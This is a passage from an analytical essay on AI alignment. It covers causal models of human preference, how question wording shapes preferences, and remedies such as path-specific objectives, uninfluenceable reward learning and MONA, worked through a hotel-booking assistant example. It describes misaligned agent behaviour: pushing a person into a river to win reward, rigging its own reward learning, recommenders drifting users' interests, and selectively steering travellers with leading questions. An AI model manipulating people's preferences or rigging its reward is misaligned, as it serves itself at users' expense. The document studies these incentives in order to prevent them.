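Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, add a context variable C, such as a person's expertise or objective, to the causal diagram for training on human comparisons. The prompt and the two AI responses are the treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and the person's choice between the responses is the outcome. C has an arrow to the reward the person assigns to each response. If people write their own prompts, C also has an arrow to the prompt, which makes it a confounder. Doctors, for example,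 are more likely to ask about obscure medical topics and also more likely to enjoy answers full of jargon. A model that omits C might predict that everyone wants jargon when the topic is obscure.

The remedy is to estimate preferences separately for each value of C. For this to work without further assumptions, people in every context must have some chance of seeing every comparison. In symbols, for a prompt x, responses y and y′, and any context c,

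0 < P(x, y, y′ | C = c) < 1

Statisticians call this overlap. If only business travellers asked about early breakfast, there would be no overlap, and the hotel assistant would have no evidence about which hotel a holidaymaker who asked about it would want.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of missing overlap. They used a well-known dataset in which some prompts are requests for help and others are attempts to provoke harmful replies. People originally judged responses to the first kind only for helpfulness and to the second only for harmlessness. Other researchers had since added artificial labels so that every comparison had a label for both objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model, all of which were given the labeller's objective, and varied how often that objective matched the type of prompt.

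When the two always matched in the training data, all three models scored below 55% on examples where they didn't match, barely better than guessing. The models did better when the training data included more mismatched examples. They also did better with a design that learned one shared description of each response and then predicted the two objectives separately, and better still when training discouraged that description from revealing the labeller's objective. Developers often don't know a labeller's objective, so the problem would be harder in practice than in this experiment.

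The number of contexts is a further problem. Ten yes-or-no facts about a trip produce 1,024 combinations. If each combination has its own node, the diagram can fit any pattern of answers but can't predict anything about a context nobody has tried. To make such predictions, the modeller has to assume that contexts with similar features produce similar preferences, and then find the right features. In another of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments, a response's reward depended on how truthful it was and how well it followed instructions. When these two features were uncorrelated in the training data, the model judged 64.5% of comparisons correctly in a test set where they were negatively correlated. When their correlation in the training data was 0.9, it judged 57.8% correctly.

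Context nodes work best when the context is a fact about the person or the trip that the assistant can't affect. If the context is the wording of the assistant's own question, the diagram needs one node for what the traveller wants after a neutral question and another for what they want after a leading one. The assistant then decides which node matters by choosing which wording to use.

### Splitting the preference into parts

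A preference may also vary because it is mixed with other mental states. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about how that person currently evaluates outcomes. They call θ a "cognitive state" because such methods pick up beliefs, emotions and biases along with preferences. For example, a method that assumed a weak chess player knew what they were doing might infer that the player wanted to lose.

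Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw some of these parts separately. Their model has a world state x, a preference state θ and a belief state b, as well as the AI's action a and an interaction variable m, which covers how the system presents information and asks questions. All five affect what happens next:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

The diagram separates elicitation, m, from a, and allows m to affect preferences. The separation is meant to let a modeller tell how much of a change in preferences came from the trained system and how much came from the way people designed the interaction. In the hotel example, however, the assistant picks the wording itself, so m would be one of its decisions.

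A separate belief node can distinguish people who would have the same value on a single preference node. Suppose two travellers are choosing between a quiet hotel and a lively one, and both think the lively hotel's bar is worth 15 points. The first values quiet at 2 points per decibel and believes the quiet hotel is 5 decibels quieter. The second values it at 1 point per decibel and believes the difference is 10 decibels. Quiet is therefore worth 10 points to each of them, and both choose the lively hotel. If the assistant then shows them accurate readings of a 10-decibel difference, their tastes stay the same, but quiet becomes worth 20 points to the first traveller, who switches hotels. The second stays with the lively one.

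Without the readings, the assistant could not have told these travellers apart by their choice of hotel, because that choice depends on the product of taste and belief. It could have asked them how noisy they thought the street was, but their answers might also have depended on the wording of the question. Carroll and colleagues think separate belief nodes are worthwhile but expect it to be very difficult to separate every such factor from preferences. They also point out that the modeller must still choose an objective that gives the assistant no reason to worsen people's beliefs. One option is to score outcomes by how people would judge them if their beliefs were correct.

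As with total cholesterol, a split is most clearly necessary when different ways of creating the same preference have different consequences later.

Beliefs and tastes may not fully explain the effect of wording, since a question about rest needn't tell the traveller anything new. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a theory from political science that could explain the rest of the effect, in which people hold many considerations about an issue and answer based on whichever are salient at the time. Suppose a traveller has three reasons to want quiet (sleep, an early start and a dislike of crowds) and two to want the lively hotel (food and company). A question brings three of the five to mind, and the traveller goes with the majority of those three.

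If the three come up at random, there are ten possible combinations, and seven favour quiet. If the question mentions sleep, so that sleep is always one of the three, the chance of "quiet" rises to five in six, or 83%. Mentioning food instead lowers it to 50%. The traveller's five considerations are the same however the question is worded, so the modeller can draw them as a node upstream of the question. The three that come to mind are a separate node, with arrows from both the five considerations and the wording.

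One could describe this traveller as having a weak preference for quiet. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts this kind of description for someone who chooses one response over another in 75% of contexts, and considers it reasonable to train on such data. But the percentage depends on which contexts the researcher includes. This traveller's figure is 70%, 83% or 50% depending on the question, and the five considerations don't make any one of these the true strength of the preference.

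The parts can also conflict. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, and say it is unclear which should have authority when they disagree. A traveller may want a drink at the bar, aim to sleep well, and think of themselves as someone who enjoys meeting strangers. Drawing a separate node for each makes the conflict visible, but someone still has to decide which nodes the utility depends on.

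### Replacing the preference with a response function

In all these diagrams, the modeller looks for a version of the preference that is fixed before the question is asked. The modeller can instead let the preference form afterwards and draw only what determines how it will form. This is the person's response function, which maps each possible question to the answer the person would give. In the diagram, the response function is a node with no arrow from the question, and the person's answer depends on both the response function and the question.

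Kobalczyk and van der Schaar already assume something similar. In their framework, each person has a potential answer L(x; y, y′) to every comparison of two responses to a prompt, although researchers observe only the answer to the comparison the person saw. To represent the effects of wording, a modeller would add the question q, giving L(q; x, y, y′). Assuming that these potential answers exist is weaker than assuming a fixed preference, because the answers don't have to agree with one another or follow any ranking.

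As a simple example, we can assign each traveller in model (b) of the hotel booking a number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A traveller comes to want quiet after the neutral question if u is below 0.5, and after the leading question if u is below 0.8.

| Value of u | Share of travellers | After the neutral question | After the leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 50% | Wants quiet | Wants quiet |
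| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30% | Wants lively | Wants quiet |
| Above 0.8 | 20% | Wants lively | Wants lively |

In this model, u is a proper causal variable. It exists before the question, the question doesn't affect it, and changing it can change what the traveller comes to want. If something lowered a traveller's u from 0.6 to 0.4, the neutral question would lead them to want quiet, while the leading question would have the same effect as before. A researcher would need evidence that some feature of real travellers, such as tiredness or sensitivity to noise, plays this role, because otherwise u is only a convenient way to write down the percentages.

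The percentages don't establish the middle row of the table, either. 50% of travellers want quiet after the neutral question and 80% after the leading one, but no traveller can answer both as a first question. Some travellers might want quiet after the neutral question and the lively hotel after the leading one. If 20% were like this, 30% would want quiet after both questions, 50% would want it only after the leading question, and nobody would want the lively hotel after both. The totals would still be 50% and 80%. The share of travellers whose preference depends on the question could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

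Using a single number u assumes that there are no contrary travellers. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025), a paper on how marketing affects choice, similarly assumes that framing an option can only raise its perceived utility, though people differ in how susceptible they are. If the leading question frames only the quiet hotel, anyone who would choose that hotel without the framing must also choose it with the framing. Jones's proof implies that without a restriction like this, a response function could fit any data.

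The assistant could test the restriction with returning travellers by asking the neutral question on one trip and the leading question on the next, after the first preference has worn off. If each traveller keeps the same u, nobody should say "quiet" the first time and "lively" the second. If u takes a new random value on every trip, 10% should (0.5 × 0.2). In that case u would still cause each preference, but learning it on one trip would not help the assistant on the next.

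Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the question changes what people want, because model (a), where the question only biases reports, has the same response functions for answers. To find out, the assistant would still have to ask again during the same stay or see how travellers liked the hotel.

If model (b) is right, u determines what a traveller will want after each question, but for the 30% with u between 0.5 and 0.8, it doesn't determine what they want before they are asked anything. A modeller could treat the neutral question as the default and say that these travellers "really" want the lively hotel, but more information about the travellers would not show whether that choice of default was correct.

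Knowing u could also help an assistant in an unwelcome way. As before, suppose a quiet match is worth 1 and a lively match 0.6, but travellers find the leading question pushy, so asking it subtracts 0.1. An assistant that doesn't know u does best by asking everyone the leading question, for an average of 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82. An assistant that knows u can ask that question only of the 30% whose preference it will change and ask everyone else the neutral one, for an average of 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.89. Since u is upstream of the question, the value of information for u is well defined. Here it is 0.07, all of which comes from knowing which travellers the assistant can steer.

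## Removing the incentive to shape preferences that lack a clear baseline

An assistant that knew travellers' response functions could steer exactly those travellers whose preference depends on the question. A designer can prevent this by changing the assistant's objective so that steering no longer improves its score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general method, which scores every action as if the person's preference were what it would have been under a chosen default action. If the preference existed before the assistant did anything, almost any default will recover it. If it forms only when the assistant asks, different defaults can give different preferences, and someone has to choose between them.

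### How the objective works

The designer first divides the agent's surroundings into delicate state and robust state. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because a designer may not know how to rank them, or may think it wrong for a news feed to favour some over others. The price of a share may be another, since the law can forbid a trading system from moving it on purpose. Leaving such a variable out of the reward doesn't protect it, because a news feed rewarded only for clicks can still get more of them by changing users' beliefs.

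Next, the designer chooses a default action, written ā. To score any action a, the designer uses a causal model to work out

1. the value Z_ā that the delicate state would have if the agent took the default action, and
2. the utility that would result if the agent took action a while the delicate state had the value Z_ā.

An ordinary agent maximizes E[U(a, Z_a)], in which the delicate state responds to whatever the agent does. An agent with a path-specific objective maximizes

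E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The name comes from Pearl's work on path-specific effects, which travel along some arrows in a diagram but not others. The objective counts every effect of the action except those that pass through Z. In the edited model, no path leads from the decision to the delicate state, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over that state. This works only if Z_ā doesn't depend on anything the agent's current action affects.

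The arrow still exists in the real world, however, so the agent may change people's preferences as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which means that unintended influence on the delicate state is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

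### A blocked path and a drifting audience

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. There is a long path and a short one, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1 | Reward of 1 |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10 |
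| Push the person | Person falls in, no reward | Nothing happens |

When a person blocks the short path, an ordinary agent pushes them into the river and collects a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues treated the person's position as delicate and held it at "on the path" when scoring the agent's plans. The short path then counts as blocked even if the agent pushes the person, so pushing gains nothing. The agent takes the long path and gets a reward of 1.

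The agent can still respond to changes it did not plan, so it takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason. A version that acted at random a tenth of the time averaged 1.43, because it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then used the open path. This flexibility is often useful, but it also means that the corresponding hotel assistant would book the quiet hotel for a traveller it had accidentally steered towards quiet.

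The example is persuasive partly because the default is obvious. The person was standing on the path and would have stayed there if the agent had not pushed them.

The second experiment used Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulated recommender system, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more likely to return when they click on a recommendation, and more interested in whatever the system shows them. Periodically, copies of the most successful systems replace the least successful ones, which favours systems that make their audience more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as robust, because they considered it fair for a service to win loyalty by being good.

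Over 2,000 steps, the simulated users' interests drifted less under the path-specific objective than under the ordinary one, but they still drifted. Recommendations were about as accurate, and loyalty changed at about the same rate. Interests drifted even when a system recommended articles at random, because the simulated users grow to like what they see. An accurate recommender also tends to show people the same topics repeatedly, which strengthens their interest in those topics even if the recommender has no incentive to do so.

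The simulation is much simpler than a real audience, but it shows that removing the incentive doesn't guarantee safety. A traveller who forms a preference when asked any question is in a similar position to these users, since even an assistant with no incentive to influence the traveller has to ask something.

### Freezing a preference

Designers can supply the value Z_ā by simulating what would happen under a policy they trust, using a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or holding the state at a value recorded earlier. Farquhar and colleagues prefer simulation in principle and treat the other two methods as approximations. They also show that several older proposals amount to one of these methods.

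One way to hold the state fixed is to freeze a preference model. The designer trains a model of what a user likes, stops updating it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's mind, because the frozen model's predictions stay the same. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, excluding the effect of posts the user saw later.

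Carroll and colleagues, whose formal model of changing preferences includes Bob and the conspiracy theories, object that freezing can lock people into the preferences they have when the designer builds the model. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he somehow returns to his original outlook. Retraining the model periodically might not help, because a conspiracy theorist would ask for more conspiracy theories.

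Freezing can also favour actions that change the preference. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that scores everything by his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he is. His change of heart does not raise the score, but is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

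Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a milder kind of lock-in, in which the assistant does update its picture of the person, but slowly. Simulated people live in changing surroundings. At each step,

- the person closes a fraction w of the gap between their own values and those that suit the surroundings,
- the assistant's model of the person moves a fraction λ (lambda) of the way towards the person's current values, and
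- the assistant's influence pulls the person a fraction α (alpha) of the way back towards that model.

If the surroundings change at a steady rate and nothing else affects the person, their values eventually lag by (1 + α/λ)/w steps. With w = 0.1 and no assistant, the lag is 10 steps. With α = 0.1, it is 20 steps if λ is also 0.1, and 110 steps if λ is 0.01. If the model is fully frozen, λ is zero and the lag keeps growing. The simulation assumes that the surroundings determine which values are best, so it can't show that people are wrong to keep their old values. It does show how an assistant could slow a change that people would otherwise make themselves.

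Freezing preferences has a more basic problem in model (b) of the hotel booking, where 30 of every 100 travellers have no preference to freeze until someone asks them. If the designer builds the frozen model by asking them, the wording of that earlier question becomes the default.

### Learning a reward without influencing it

The other main proposal simulates a policy instead of recording a state. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider agents that learn their reward function while also trying to maximize it. They call the learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment alone determine the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. In symbols, the probability of a reward function R after a history h of actions and observations has to take the form

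P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ (mu) ranges over the possible environments. The history changes how likely each environment is, but not which reward function goes with it.

Their running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask recommends. A banker earns a reward of 10 and a doctor earns 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either one reveals the answer. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask first. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable, because the agent's choice changes which reward function it should expect to learn. Model (b) is also riggable, because the leading question raises the share of travellers who want quiet from 50% to 80%.

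A process can also be influenceable without being riggable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other. Choosing which parent to ask doesn't change the odds, but it changes the result whenever the parents disagree.

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent maximizes the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that message about what the person would have written.

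The test environment was a small grid where every step subtracts 0.1 from the score and the father is closer than the mother. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as the correct one. In one test, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew this. An ordinary agent, without the default, avoided asking either parent so that it could remain officially undecided, and went straight for the banker's money. This plan scored 4.9 under its own objective but −0.1 by the mother's standard. The default removed this serious fault, and the agent that used it went directly to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

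The test in which the parents' answers were independent is closer to the hotel case. The ordinary agent asked the father, because he was nearer, and expected an average of 5.2. The agent with the default asked the mother and averaged 5.0. Judged by the mother's answers, the ordinary agent averaged 2.45. But nothing in the grid makes either parent the better authority. If the designers had made asking the father the default, his answers would have been the correct ones. The agent that asked him would then have averaged 5.2, and one that asked the mother would have averaged 2.25.

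### Trying the method on the hotel

In model (b), travellers with a response threshold u below 0.5 want quiet after either question, and the 30% with u between 0.5 and 0.8 want quiet only after the leading one. A quiet match is still worth 1 and a lively match 0.6. Suppose the designer marks the preference as delicate and draws the answer as depending directly on u and the question. The assistant asks a question, hears the traveller's actual answer, and makes the best booking it can. The designer scores that booking by the preference the traveller would have had after the default question.

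With the neutral question as the default, 50 of every 100 travellers count as wanting quiet. If the assistant asks the neutral question, every answer matches the preference that counts, and the average is 0.80. If it asks the leading question, 30 of the 80 travellers who say "quiet" count as wanting the lively hotel, and the average falls to 0.62. Both averages are the same as in model (a), where the leading question only biased the answers.

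With the leading question as the default, 80 travellers count as wanting quiet, and the assistant averages 0.92 by asking that question. If it asks the neutral question instead, 50 travellers say "lively", but 30 of them count as wanting quiet. Booking the quiet hotel for those 50 yields 30, while booking the lively one yields 20 × 0.6 = 12. After the neutral question, the assistant therefore does best by booking the quiet hotel for everyone, which averages 0.80 and overrules all 50 travellers who asked for the lively hotel.

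| Default question | Score for asking the neutral question | Score for asking the leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Leading | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Whichever question the designer chooses as the default is the best one to ask, so the designer can't use the scores to choose the default. The 0.92 is the highest figure in the table only because, under the leading default, more travellers count as wanting the hotel that is worth more.

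The assistant's reason to ask the neutral question also depends on how the designer draws the diagram. If the designer instead draws the answer as an effect of the preference, as in the original diagram of model (b), holding the preference at its default value also changes the answers in the calculation. With the neutral question as the default, travellers who hear the leading question would be calculated to answer as if they had heard the neutral one, so both questions would score 0.80. With the leading question as the default, both would score 0.92. The assistant would have no incentive to steer anyone, but it would also have no reason to avoid the leading question, which would still turn 30 travellers towards quiet in reality.

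Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide how to divide a real situation into variables, and the two drawings show how much can depend on that choice. They also note that a designer needs to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard for beliefs and other mental states. In the hotel example, the only evidence of the preference may be the answer whose wording is in dispute.

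Another limit is that experiments usually can't identify path-specific effects that extend over several steps. A designer can calculate these effects in a simulation by rerunning the same person with a different action, but needs extra assumptions to estimate them for real people. For example, the score of 0.62 depends on the assumption that nobody responds contrarily. If 20% of travellers wanted quiet only after the neutral question, which the percentages allow, the leading question would score 0.50 under the neutral default. Experiments that ask each traveller one question can show only that the score lies between 0.50 and 0.62.

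### What could justify a default

Defenders of the method can fairly reply that designers need only an agreed default to use it, not a ranking of preferences. People who disagree about whether a quiet evening is better than a lively one may still agree that the assistant should ask a plain question. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for cases where a ranking is unavailable or would be wrong to impose, so its failure to provide one is not an objection. The choice of default also matters only for some people. In model (b) without contrary travellers, 70 of every 100 want the same hotel after either question, so the default affects only what counts as the preference of the other 30.

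The agreement for those 30 needs some basis, and an obvious candidate is what would have happened without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues define influence this way because, they say, anyone who claims that a system influenced a person must say "relative to what?" They compare the system with a policy that always does nothing, but admit that it can be hard to say what doing nothing means in practice.

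If nobody asks the travellers anything, half of them still want quiet, perhaps because of the weather or something a taxi driver said. Using these preferences as the default replaces the assistant's influence with those other influences. The default must also specify which travellers want quiet. If they are the ones with u below 0.5, the scores are the same as under the neutral default. If they are an unrelated half, the answers to either question reveal nothing about the preference used for scoring. The assistant would then do best to ignore the answers and book quiet for everyone, for an average score of 0.50.

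A designer could use random behaviour as a stand-in for doing nothing. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest comparing a recommender's effects with those of one that picks items at random. This is one of their standards for "safe shifts", which are changes that a designer trusts not to be especially harmful. In simulations, they trained recommenders whose effects stayed close to such shifts while still getting clicks. They accept that the approach will penalize some harmless changes. But random recommendations also moved preferences in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. How they move preferences depends on which items are in the pool. Similarly, the effect of randomly wording a question about hotels depends on which wordings someone put on the list.

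Another option, considered by Carroll and colleagues, is to permit a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. In the hotel case, a traveller who wants quiet and one who wants the lively hotel would rank the two bookings in opposite orders, so the assistant can't make either booking more likely than it would be if the assistant did nothing. This rule protects people from steering, but it leaves the assistant with almost nothing it can do, and it still requires a definition of doing nothing.

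The most promising basis for a default is probably the traveller's own consent. If a traveller told the assistant, "Always remind me about sleep before I book," the leading question would be a reasonable default for them. That instruction may also depend on context and wording, but a traveller could have a settled view about how they want an assistant to treat them without having a settled preference between two unfamiliar hotels.

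### Judging the way a preference forms

A designer could judge whether the assistant behaved properly while the preference was forming, instead of asking what the person would otherwise have wanted. *MONA* (2025) describes a technical version of this idea, in which agents respond only to the immediate reward for an action and a reviewer's approval of that action. The reviewer can take long-term effects into account. Such an agent may have an incentive to control the state its action immediately produces, but it has none to control later states. A hotel assistant of this kind would gain nothing from making the later booking easier. However, in model (b) the preference forms as soon as the traveller hears the question, so it is part of the immediate state. If the reviewer approves of questions that leave travellers easy to please, the assistant again has an incentive to shape the preference.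 The reviewer therefore needs a standard for good questions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for such standards in social roles. They argue that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. In their view, a good assistant helps people make informed choices and doesn't pretend to know the best option when the options are hard to compare. It also avoids manipulating people, while letting their values change through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection, choice and even drift.

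For the hotel, the parties might agree that an assistant should mention both rest and nightlife, and should never choose a wording because of the preference it will produce. An auditor could check the first rule by reading the question, without working out what anyone would have wanted after a different one, which is an advantage over a path-specific objective. The rule about motives is harder to check, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. The agreed question also acts much like a default, because what 30 travellers end up wanting still depends on it. But the parties would defend it as a fair way to treat people, and wouldn't have to claim that it reveals what those people wanted all along.

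Kanwal and Tran offer a more formal approach, which they call constructive alignment. They treat alignment as the task of governing how preferences develop, and accept that AI systems will inevitably influence them. In their framework, a system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints that they call meta-preferences:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
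- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would object to what happened, judging by their preferences at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system moves the person's preferences away from a reference path.
- Epistemic integrity requires that the system not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

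Four of these can work without specifying what the person would otherwise have preferred, but in model (b) they would probably permit the leading question. A traveller who came to want quiet and slept well has no complaint at the end of the stay, so the result passes reflective endorsement. Asking about a good night's rest needn't give anyone a false belief. Inner coherence might fail for a few travellers who now want quiet but think of themselves as people who love nightlife, but requiring it would not rule out the steering as such.

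Keeping options open helps in hotel models (a) and (c). If travellers could switch hotels for free on arrival, the average after the leading question would rise from 0.62 to 0.80 in model (a) and from 0.50 to 0.80 in model (c). In model (b) it would stay at 0.92, still 0.12 higher than after the neutral question, because the travellers whom the leading question had steered would not want to switch.

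Bounded influence can rule out the steering, but it needs a baseline. Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between people's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a reference policy, π₀. The share of people who want quiet differs by 30 percentage points between the leading question and the neutral one. A limit of 20 would therefore rule out the leading question if π₀ asks the neutral one, but would rule out the neutral question if π₀ asks the leading one. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the reference should depend on the setting, so it might be minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in education, where pupils are supposed to change. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention can be inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. They leave the choice of π₀ open, as one of the value judgments that designers ought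 to make explicit.
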